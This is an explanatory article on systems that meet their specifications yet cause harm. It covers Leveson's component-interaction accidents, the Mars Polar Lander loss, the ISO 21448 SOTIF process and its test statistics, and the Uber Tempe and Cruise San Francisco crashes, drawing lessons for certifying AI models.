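# ISO 21448 and the 737 MAX: what systems that met their specifications and were still unsafe teach about certifying AI models

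## How can a system meet its specification and still be unsafe?

An engineered system can do everything its designers specified and still injure people. Safety engineers have long studied such accidents in aerospace and heavy industry, and people who assess artificial-intelligence (AI) models now face a version of the same problem. They can learn from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

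ISO 21448 is the international road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a specification or limits in performance. It covers ways a car can become dangerous when nothing in it has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that moved the tail stabilizer to push the nose down. Wrong sensor readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people in total.

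### The basic terms

An electric room heater's specification states what it must do, such as hold the air at the temperature on the dial and switch off if it tips over. Verification checks that the heater does those things, and an engineer can do it on a bench with a thermometer. Validation checks that a heater which does those things gives people what they need in real rooms, with children and curtains in them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes this as the difference between building "the system right" and building "the right system".

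A fault is a defect in a part that can stop the part from doing what its specification requires, such as a heater thermostat whose contacts have welded shut. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as a heater's hot grille being within reach of cloth. Faults often create hazards, but a hazard can also exist without a fault. If a draught blows a curtain against the grille, the curtain may catch fire even though the heater is upright, its thermostat is working, and it would still pass every bench test.

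A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the heater, it might combine the bench results with a study of where people put heaters, and it would have to show how the two together support the claim. The stated use matters because evidence that is sufficient for a bare concrete workshop may be far from sufficient for a nursery.

Several links connect what people need to what a machine does, and any of them can fail. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote lecture on software assurance, Shaw (2026) separates them: the code must match its module's specification, the whole system must match the system specification, that specification must faithfully represent the requirement, and the result must be fit for its purpose in the world. Shaw complains that most assurance methods deal with the code. The link between requirement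 and specification is especially hard to check, because the checker must understand both the world and the machine.

### Accidents in which no part fails

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) distinguishes two main types of accident. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail, such as when a valve sticks, or a pump seizes and overloads the next pump. In a component-interaction accident, the harm comes from how the parts affect one another, and every part may be meeting its own requirements.

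The distinction depends on a strict reading of "failure". A component fails when it does not perform the function its requirements define. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. We would not say the brakes had failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Likewise, a component that does something dangerous because its requirements call for it has not failed.

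This is why Leveson treats reliability as a property of parts and safety as a property of systems. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified behaviour over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can measure it for a single valve on a test rig. The engineer cannot measure the valve's safety without knowing which plant it sits in, what flows through it and what happens when it closes. Leveson admits in a footnote that the contrast is slightly oversimplified, because heat or magnetic interference can change how reliable a part is. Even so, a part's basic reliability, unlike its safety, has a meaning in isolation.

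A whole system, like a single part, can be reliable and still unsafe. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. In Leveson's terms, making chemicals is the plant's mission, and not harming the neighbours is a constraint on how the operators may pursue it. A specification can cover the mission thoroughly but the constraints inadequately. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if its designers make each part fail into a harmless state. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does because the pressure inside is higher.

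More reliable parts still help when the danger is that a part will break. Leveson argues that they don't help when a design combines working parts in an unsafe way, and that such designs become more common as software connects more components in ways their designers cannot fully think through.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson illustrates the component-interaction accident with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It went silent on schedule before its descent and never made contact again. To save money, the project had decided not to send data during the descent, so any account of the loss is an inference. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board named a premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. It had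 little doubt about this cause but could not rule out others.

The lander had three folded legs, which sprang out about 1,500 metres above the surface while the craft still hung from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was to cut them as soon as any leg's sensor detected contact. It sampled the sensors every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown.

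The jolt of unfolding also triggered the sensors. In ground tests these spurious signals mostly lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was bound to produce two positive readings in a row. The software then stored "touchdown" for that leg, and nothing in the code cleared the entry afterwards. At 40 metres the radar enabled the shutdown logic. A routine first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that showed contact at that moment, but the jolt was long over, so they all passed. With a touchdown stored, a sensor that had passed the check and the logic enabled, every condition for shutdown was met. The engines would have stopped at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

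JPL recorded that engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister craft twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and that at least one leg gave a long enough signal each time.

The software specification lacked a system-level requirement that should have prevented all this. The system-level document required sensor sampling to start before the craft entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor steady, but added that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface" (a figure the project later changed to 40). When engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, turned the system requirements into a software specification, they carried over the other touchdown requirements but left that sentence out. The sentence also did not mention spurious signals from the legs, so a programmer who read it would not have learned what it was meant to prevent.

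Unit tests verify stated requirements, and this requirement was no longer among them. Testers simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it. This gave the engineers some confidence in the design, although it could not cope with a brief signal. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This test might have exposed the problem, but an error in a drawing had led to miswired sensors and no signal got through. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not repeat the unfolding.

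Some people already had the missing information. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the spurious signal, but two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensor. Shortly before the landing, a JPL team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible way to lose the craft, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The error, which took one line of code to correct, came to light only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the sister craft pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines cut out anyway.

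Leveson writes that the lander's legs and software both performed as their requirements specified. The software did meet its own specification, but it violated the system requirements one level up, because it acted on a reading from 1,500 metres when those requirements prohibited any use of the data above 40 metres. Whether the software "complied" therefore depends on which document it is judged against, and the same question arises with the 737 MAX.

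The case is also evidence against the strongest form of Leveson's view, that techniques for making software match its requirements have little or no effect on safety. JPL concluded that a unit test would have caught the problem if protection against the spurious signals had been a software requirement. Ordinary component testing was good enough here, but the testers were working from an incomplete list of requirements.

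### Three ways to comply and cause harm

Most simply, the specification can omit a hazard. The heater's designers never considered curtains, and the lander's software specification did not mention signals from the unfolding legs. Even the most careful verification cannot fix such an omission, because it checks only the requirements that were written down.

A specification may also address the right danger but rest on a false assumption about the world or the system's operators. Kroll and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that American health-care providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. It would still have passed a check of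 how accurately it predicted costs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was hiding it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the US House of Representatives also counted faulty assumptions about pilot performance among the causes of the 737 MAX crashes.

A system can also be unsafe when each part has its own specification but nobody specifies the combination. Shaw retells a case from 1995 in which David Garlan and colleagues tried to build one system from software components that other programmers had designed for reuse. The components exchanged messages in incompatible ways, and several were each built to run the program's main loop, which only one can do. The programmers had documented their components in good faith, but they had no reason to mention a feature that causes no trouble until a second component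 has it. Nobody was hurt, but the same problem becomes dangerous when the components control engines or medicines.

Real accidents can fall into more than one category. The lander's specification omitted a hazard partly because the people who knew how the legs behaved and the people who wrote the software worked on separate parts, with too little systems engineering between them. The categories are still worth separating because they call for different work. A longer list of hazards will not correct a wrong belief about how pilots react, and engineers cannot learn how two components interact from a realistic trial of only one.

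### Certifying an AI model one property at a time

No one can specify a general-purpose AI model the way they can specify a heater, because no one can list the right response to every request. Assessors can instead choose properties, each a single checkable statement about the model, such as that it refuses at least 99 per cent of requests for help in making a nerve agent. To check this one, an assessor runs a large set of such requests through the model, counts the refusals and accepts the claim if the count is high enough. Certifying a model property by property means repeating this for other properties, such as bias and resistance to manipulated inputs, and treating the collection of passes as grounds for approving the model.

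There are good reasons to work this way. A second assessor can repeat the count and check the result. When a model misses the threshold, its developers know what to work on. A narrow claim such as "refuses 99 per cent of these requests" also leaves much less room for argument than "safe". And the assessor often has no choice, because a developer may sell one model to thousands of businesses, and nobody knows at the time of the test what they will all build with it. The assessor is then like Leveson's engineer, who can measure how the valve behaves but cannot say whether the plant is safe. On cost, Shaw adds that any given piece of software needs only some of the many properties one might want from it, and that engineers should decide, for each use, how much confidence each important property deserves.

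The doubt is whether a collection of passes justifies approval. Kroll and colleagues class benchmark scores for safety, fairness or alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as properties of a component. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. They argue that interactions still matter when the component is a single large model, because it combines a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions that interact within it. Dobbe denies that a well-performing model is always necessary. This fits Leveson's remark about safe systems with unreliable parts, since a model may not need to be very good if the surrounding system can contain its mistakes.

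The 99 per cent in the example was measured for one model on one set of requests. Whether a chemical supplier can safely put that model in charge of its orders also depends on who can place an order, what the ordering software does with the model's replies, and whether anyone looks at an unusual purchase before it ships.

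## What does ISO 21448 require of a carmaker?

Carmakers already had ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 21448. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 ask what would happen if a chip failed, or if a programming error made the software depart from its specification, and they add safeguards. They do not ask whether the specification was a good one. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current edition of ISO 21448, states that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

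That assumption is risky when a car brakes or steers according to what its sensors detect. An automatic emergency brake measures the distance to objects ahead and stops the car if a collision looks imminent. Suppose its radar picks up a metal sign over the road and the software classifies the sign as a stationary car. The brake then comes on in moving traffic, and the driver behind may hit the car, even though nothing has broken. The radar picked up a real echo, the software ran as written, and the brakes responded correctly to its command.

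ISO acknowledges that one could call such weaknesses systematic faults, meaning errors built into every copy of a design, but it covers them in a separate standard because engineers need different methods to deal with them. Engineers can find a coding error by comparing the software with its specification, but they can't discover that way that the radar is bad at judging height.

### From 2016 to the second edition

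ISO began work on ISO 21448 in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a close reading of the standard by engineers at the German Aerospace Center. In January 2019 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) as a publicly available specification, which gives an industry guidance before a full standard is ready. It mainly covered emergency systems and driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where the car helps with steering or speed but a human must watch the road. The full standard, published in June 2022, extends to level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere, and adds a clause on monitoring cars after they are sold.

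ISO standards are voluntary, but some regulations refer to ISO 21448. UN Regulation 157, which sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. Putze and colleagues write that, under Germany's regulation on autonomous driving, complying with ISO 21448 is enough to show that a safety assessment meets the state of the art.

ISO is revising ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It registered a project for a second edition on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft has the same published scope as the 2022 edition, which remains current until the second edition replaces it. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, and had a working draft of the vocabulary by March 2026.

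### What counts as an insufficiency

ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or its implementation". The intended functionality is what the carmaker has specified for the whole vehicle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. The definition allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable and defend the decision.

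A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. An insufficiency of specification is a specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour, for example because it is incomplete. ISO's examples include a cruise control whose designers did not fully specify a following distance, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a processor's speed.

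The overhead sign could expose either a flawed specification or a limitation of the radar. The specification might require the software to brake for any large, stationary metal object in the car's direction of travel, with no exception for objects above the roof. Or it might include that exception, but the radar might measure height too crudely for the software to apply it. A better radar would fix only the second problem.

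An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. For the emergency brake, the triggering condition might be a sign just beyond the top of a slope, where the radar of a climbing car points straight at it. The car then brakes unnecessarily, which is the hazardous behaviour. Someone could be hurt if another car is close behind and its driver can't stop in time.

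ISO 21448 places hazards at the level of the vehicle, so a radar that misreads a sign has only an "output insufficiency", which may contribute to hazardous behaviour by itself or together with weaknesses elsewhere. If the brake acts on radar alone, the radar's weakness is a single-point insufficiency. If a camera must also detect an obstacle before the brake can act, the same weakness is a multiple-point insufficiency, dangerous only when the camera is wrong as well. This is close to Leveson's view that safety is a property of systems, and the standard's bibliography includes her *Engineering a Safer World*.

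Putze and colleagues found that these definitions are circular. The standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency, but it never defines the phrase, and its diagrams explain the phrase using the terms that depend on it. They conclude that even SOTIF lacks a clear definition. They propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

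An engineer can see that braking hard for a sign is dangerous without a perfect definition. An imperfect one matters more when engineers count dangerous events, because one team may ignore a brief dab of the brakes that another records. For this reason, ISO set a threshold in a worked example from 2019, treating unintended braking as a safety violation if it lasted longer than 340 milliseconds.

### Misuse and exclusions

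Carmakers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, without causing it. For example, a driver who falls asleep while supervising an assistance system cannot correct it if it steers wrongly.

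ISO gives an example of how these problems can coincide in a car with a steering assistant and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one condition leads the assistant onto a wrong path while the driver is inattentive and another keeps the camera from detecting the inattention. A warning in the manual would therefore be a weak response to the sleeping driver, because the carmaker has to examine the camera's weakness as well as the steering assistant's.

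ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate abuse. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who puts a fake hand on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for a real one. The standard also excludes cyberattacks, injuries caused directly by the technology (such as eye damage from a laser sensor), and electric shock, fire and similar dangers unless the intended function itself causes them. It leaves out established functions for which engineers already have trusted methods, such as airbags and stability control. It does cover weaknesses in AI-based algorithms, although ISO has since issued a separate specification on AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

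ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 can cover different aspects of the same feature. For example, engineers might cap the force of the emergency brake so that a false alarm does less damage. ISO 21448 covers whether the cap is low enough, because the cap is part of the intended function. If a circuit fails and the brake exceeds the cap, ISO 26262 applies.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may meet by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. The table applies this to the emergency brake.

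| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: an overhead sign that the brake has correctly ignored in tests | Area 4: a type of bridge that nobody has tested but that causes no trouble |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a sign beyond a slope that engineers know will set off the brake | Area 3: the same sign before anyone has discovered the problem |

The carmaker tries to shrink areas 2 and 3. Someone may think of the sign during an analysis, or a test car may brake beneath one. This moves the scenario from area 3 to area 2. The car is no safer, but engineers can now work on the problem. If they improve the radar or change the braking rule, and tests show that the car no longer brakes for the sign, the scenario moves to area 1. ISO expected the average distance between unwanted actions to rise during development but to drop when developers added features,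 which can bring new problems.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), which summarises the 2022 edition, stresses that the areas represent numbers of scenarios. Their sizes do not show how much risk the scenarios carry. One badly placed sign on a commuter route may do more harm than a thousand situations that a driver would meet once in a lifetime. Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, because they are by definition unknown. ISO therefore asks carmakers to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

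### From specification to the road

To claim compliance, a carmaker must meet the objectives of the standard's nine main clauses and document proof that it has done so. ISO suggests many methods and doesn't prescribe a single accident rate, so the carmaker must choose and justify its own methods and numbers. The result is in effect a safety case for the car's intended behaviour.

The carmaker first specifies and designs the function. For the emergency brake, the engineers describe what it should do, when it operates, which sensors it uses and what the driver must do. They also record each part's known limits and how they assume other parts will use its output. In the 2019 text, ISO singled out wrong outputs reported with high confidence, because the car may already be designed to ignore low-confidence ones. A radar's wrong reading of a sign is therefore a bigger problem when it is reported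 with high confidence than with low confidence. The engineers update the specification whenever later work uncovers a new limit.

Next they identify hazards from the car's behaviour, before looking for causes. Needless hard braking could lead to a rear-end collision, and they can see this without knowing about signs. They could stop there if every resulting hazard were harmless or generally controllable, but unintended braking is neither. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that this analysis must extend beyond the operational design domain, the conditions in which the carmaker means the system to work, because a driver may use it elsewhere.

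The carmaker then sets an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain. ISO lists several principles for choosing one. A new system might have to be at least as safe as existing ones, or its makers might have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct an emergency-brake example in which unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The carmaker calculates this limit from traffic statistics. If the cars in an imaginary country drive 500 billion km a year and have 250,000 rear-end collisions, they average one collision every 2 million km, so the brake may misfire at most once every 2 million km. A carmaker can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

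The comparison overstates the harm from needless stops, because many will not end in a collision. It also overstates the benefit of an emergency brake, which cannot prevent all the human-caused collisions it is credited with preventing. In 2019 ISO described a way to refine the comparison. Engineers simulate two cars travelling at the same speed, make the front one brake for no reason, and vary the gap and the reaction time of the driver behind. If one false stop in ten led to a collision, one false stop every 200,000 km would produce one collision every 2 million km. This more lenient target is much easier to test, but it is only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about following distances and reaction times.

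The carmaker then searches for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Analysts can work forwards from a part's known limits to situations that would expose them, or backwards from road conditions and foreseeable misuse to the parts they might disrupt. The 2019 text notes that a heavy woollen coat can impair an ultrasonic sensor, and that a manhole cover or a drinks can may return a radar echo that looks like an obstacle. An overhead sign can have the same effect on radar. Analysts may also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Leveson's work, to look for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

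A low average rate is not always enough at this stage. ISO required in 2019 that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle, and gave the example of a structure that always makes the emergency brake react excessively. Stopping every car that passes under one sign would be unacceptable even if few cars in the country used that road.

If the risk is too high, the engineers modify the function. They might fit a more accurate radar, add a camera, or switch the function off where it cannot work reliably. Other functions can hand control back to the driver, if the handover is safe. In the 2019 example, the engineers limited the strength or duration of the braking, which reduces the damage from a false alarm. This limit may also make the brake less useful in a real emergency. ISO requires an estimate of how each measure affects the intended function. The engineers then revise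 the specification and repeat the analysis.

Once the carmaker expects the design to be safe enough, it writes a strategy for verification and validation. The strategy must set out which tests the carmaker will use, why those tests suit the acceptance criterion, and how they will cover the relevant range of scenarios. The carmaker also sets validation targets, which are test results that support the claim that the car meets its acceptance criterion, such as a number of hours on the road without a false stop.

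Engineers first test known scenarios, checking the sensors, the decision software, the actuators (here, the brakes) and the complete car. For the sign, they could drive towards gantries of different heights on a test track, then vary the slope, weather and traffic in simulation. In the 2019 example, the engineers eliminated every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can. They accepted that one because they assumed a can would very rarely roll in front of the car. No test of the brake could have confirmed this assumption, because it was about how often something happens on the road.

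To look for unknown scenarios, engineers test the car in conditions that they did not choose to target a known weakness. They can use long road trials, test fleets and randomised inputs. ISO suggested in 2019 that drivers should not always know what they are testing. A driver in a car with a new perception system might be told to assess its stereo, and would then be less likely to steer around situations that the system might handle badly. ISO also recommended testing in varied places, including Naples, Bangkok and Las Vegas, where the lights at night make an unusual background for a camera.

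Before release, reviewers examine the evidence and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2019 text allowed acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. After a false stop during testing, the carmaker had to provide evidence that the risk was still reasonable, but rejection was not automatic.

The last clause, new in 2022, covers cars in use. A carmaker must set up a monitoring process before release and reconsider the risk if it discovers a new hazard or if an assumption no longer holds, for example after a road authority installs a new type of gantry. Recorders in customers' cars can capture moments when an emergency system intervened or a driver unexpectedly took over. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, this also lets the carmaker check whether its estimate of the risk at release was right.

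### How many hours without an accident?

A validation target requires some statistics. In ISO's 2019 example, the events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If a car brakes needlessly λ times per hour on average, the probability of no such event in *T* hours is

*P*(no events) = *e*^(−λ*T*).

Suppose the test cars drive for *T* hours without a false stop. The 95% upper confidence bound on the false-stop rate λ is the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−λ*T*) to 0.05 gives λ*T* = −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*T*.

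The same rule works with distance. To show that the emergency brake in the imaginary country misfires less than once in 2 million km, the carmaker needs about 6 million km without a misfire. A large company could drive that far. To show that a different failure, one likely to kill someone, happens less than once in 10 million hours, the carmaker needs 30 million hours without that failure. At an average of 50 km/h that is 1.5 billion km, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 34 years.

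Accepting less confidence helps only a little. ISO notes that at 63% confidence the necessary time is 1/λ, which here is still 10 million hours. The test is also hard to pass. A car with a true rate of exactly one event in 10 million hours would have only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without one, and even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. A test planned from the start to tolerate one event would need about 47 million hours.

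The calculation uses a Poisson model, which Betschinske and colleagues say assumes that events do not happen simultaneously, that their expected number grows in proportion to the amount of driving, and that one event does not make another more or less likely. False stops caused by a sign may violate the last assumption. A test car that passes the same sign every morning may brake each time, while a car on another route never does. A million hours of driving on a few familiar roads therefore provide less information than the same amount spread across a country.

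The test driving must also resemble the driving that customers will do. If the test fleet never meets a sign beyond a slope, its clean record is no evidence that the car handles such signs safely. The car must stay the same throughout testing, too. If engineers change the software halfway through, they need a reason to believe that the hours driven with the old software still count. ISO cautioned in 2019 that an event early in testing could require more additional driving than the original target.

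### Getting by with less driving

Few carmakers can drive 1.5 billion km before selling a car, so they look for other evidence. ISO's suggestions include using experience with earlier models, simulating driving, and accounting for how often people meet the dangerous situation. Engineers can also replay recorded sensor data through new software. On the test bench, they can make the emergency brake more sensitive, so that it would react to objects further away in time. Cases where the brake almost stopped the car by mistake then show up in far fewer kilometres than actual false stops would.

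If the brake acts only when radar and camera both detect an obstacle, and their mistakes are independent, the carmaker may be able to test each sensor less than it would have to test one used alone. ISO permitted this in 2019 on condition that engineers account for any dependence between the parts. That is hard to do, because the same object can mislead both sensors. A large dark sign that returns a strong radar echo might also look like the back of a lorry to the camera.

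Scenario sampling can reduce the required testing much further. Engineers simulate many versions of a difficult situation, rather than ordinary hours in which nothing happens, and then weight the results by how often the situation occurs on real roads. Suppose a car meets a sign beyond a slope once in 1,000 hours. To keep false stops from this cause below one in 10 million hours, the brake's misfire rate must be below one in 10,000 encounters. By the same rule of three, about 30,000 varied simulated encounters without a misfire would show this at 95% confidence, in place of 30 million hours of driving.

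But the saving also depends on the simulated radar responding to signs as the real one does, and on the figure of one encounter in 1,000 hours being right. The result covers only this kind of sign, and false stops for these signs would use up the allowance of one in 10 million hours, leaving none for manhole covers or anything else.

When carmakers combine such frequencies, ISO 21448 requires them to consider whether a triggering condition tends to occur in the same places as the circumstances that make it dangerous. Overhead signs, for example, are common on fast, busy roads, where another car is also likely to be close behind. Multiplying the average frequency of signs by the average frequency of close followers would therefore understate the danger. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom worked at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply representative data on these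 correlations. Their project aims to turn recorded drives into a statistical model of traffic, but how best to represent the correlations was still an open question when they wrote.

A test result from one condition may also not hold in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines this problem for object detection with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It reviews earlier work on performance targets for parts of a car and finds none that examined whether a target met in one condition is also met in another. ISO uses the term "performance targets" without defining it. A detection rate measured on dry roads is therefore weak evidence of performance in fog until someone has tested whether one predicts the other.

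Simulation can also help find scenarios that nobody has thought of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes an AI system that creates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs them in a simulator. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the system flags a new area 3 scenario. This is useful for finding such scenarios, but it does not show how many remain, and a simulator cannot expose a radar problem that its makers did not model.

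There is still no settled way to combine all this evidence. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an industry body's summary based on a draft of the standard, noted a lack of detail on how to combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. Betschinske and colleagues later assessed the published methods for reducing road tests. They found several promising ones, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

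The difficulty grows as cars take over more of the driving. Level 3 cars drive themselves until they ask a human to take over. Betschinske and colleagues cite a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggests about as much real-world testing for these cars as for current level 2 cars. But they point out that if carmakers derived the level 3 target the way they derive the level 2 target, the required distance would be infeasible. A carmaker that follows the draft's suggestion would therefore have to support much of its safety claim with simulation and analysis, and then closely monitor the cars it sells.

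## What have automated-vehicle crashes shown about hazards without faults?

Investigators have studied several events in which automated cars killed, injured or endangered people although nothing on board had broken. These events can be used to test ISO 21448's central idea, that harm can come from a functional insufficiency and a condition that triggers it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

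The car was travelling at about 45 mph under computer control, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but it kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
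| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving parallel to the car. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never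 classified her as one because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. It gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

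Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, even without the delay, a car braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software had already lost several seconds by repeatedly reclassifying her.

The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Neither system had broken, but Uber's system, which stayed on, did not brake in time.

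That left the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. Tempe is an imperfect example of an accident in which everything meets its requirements, because Uber required its operators to watch the road and this one did not. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017 so that it could run more cars.

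After the crash, Uber's engineers made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and added jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. They removed the braking delay, let braking build up four times as fast and resolved the conflict with Volvo's brake. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber resumed road tests nine months later with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

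### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned a report from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, combines their findings into a single timeline.

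The woman was crossing against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel. The Cruise car stopped 1.8 seconds after first contact.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again. The collision software had wrongly identified a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after one. It reached 7.7 mph before a wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. The software stopped the car in response to the wheel slip, still without detecting that anyone was trapped. If the wheel hadn't slipped, the car might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

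Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies in the sense of ISO 21448. The car could not distinguish a person underneath it from a blow to its side, even though the pedestrian's legs were in view of one of its cameras throughout. Cruise described the triggering condition to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, which said the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. A mapping error also helped to start the manoeuvre, so the finding of no failure holds only if wrong map data does not count as a fault.

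Pulling over was meant as a safety measure. Engineers call its goal a "minimal risk condition", which means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The public had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects this pressure encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

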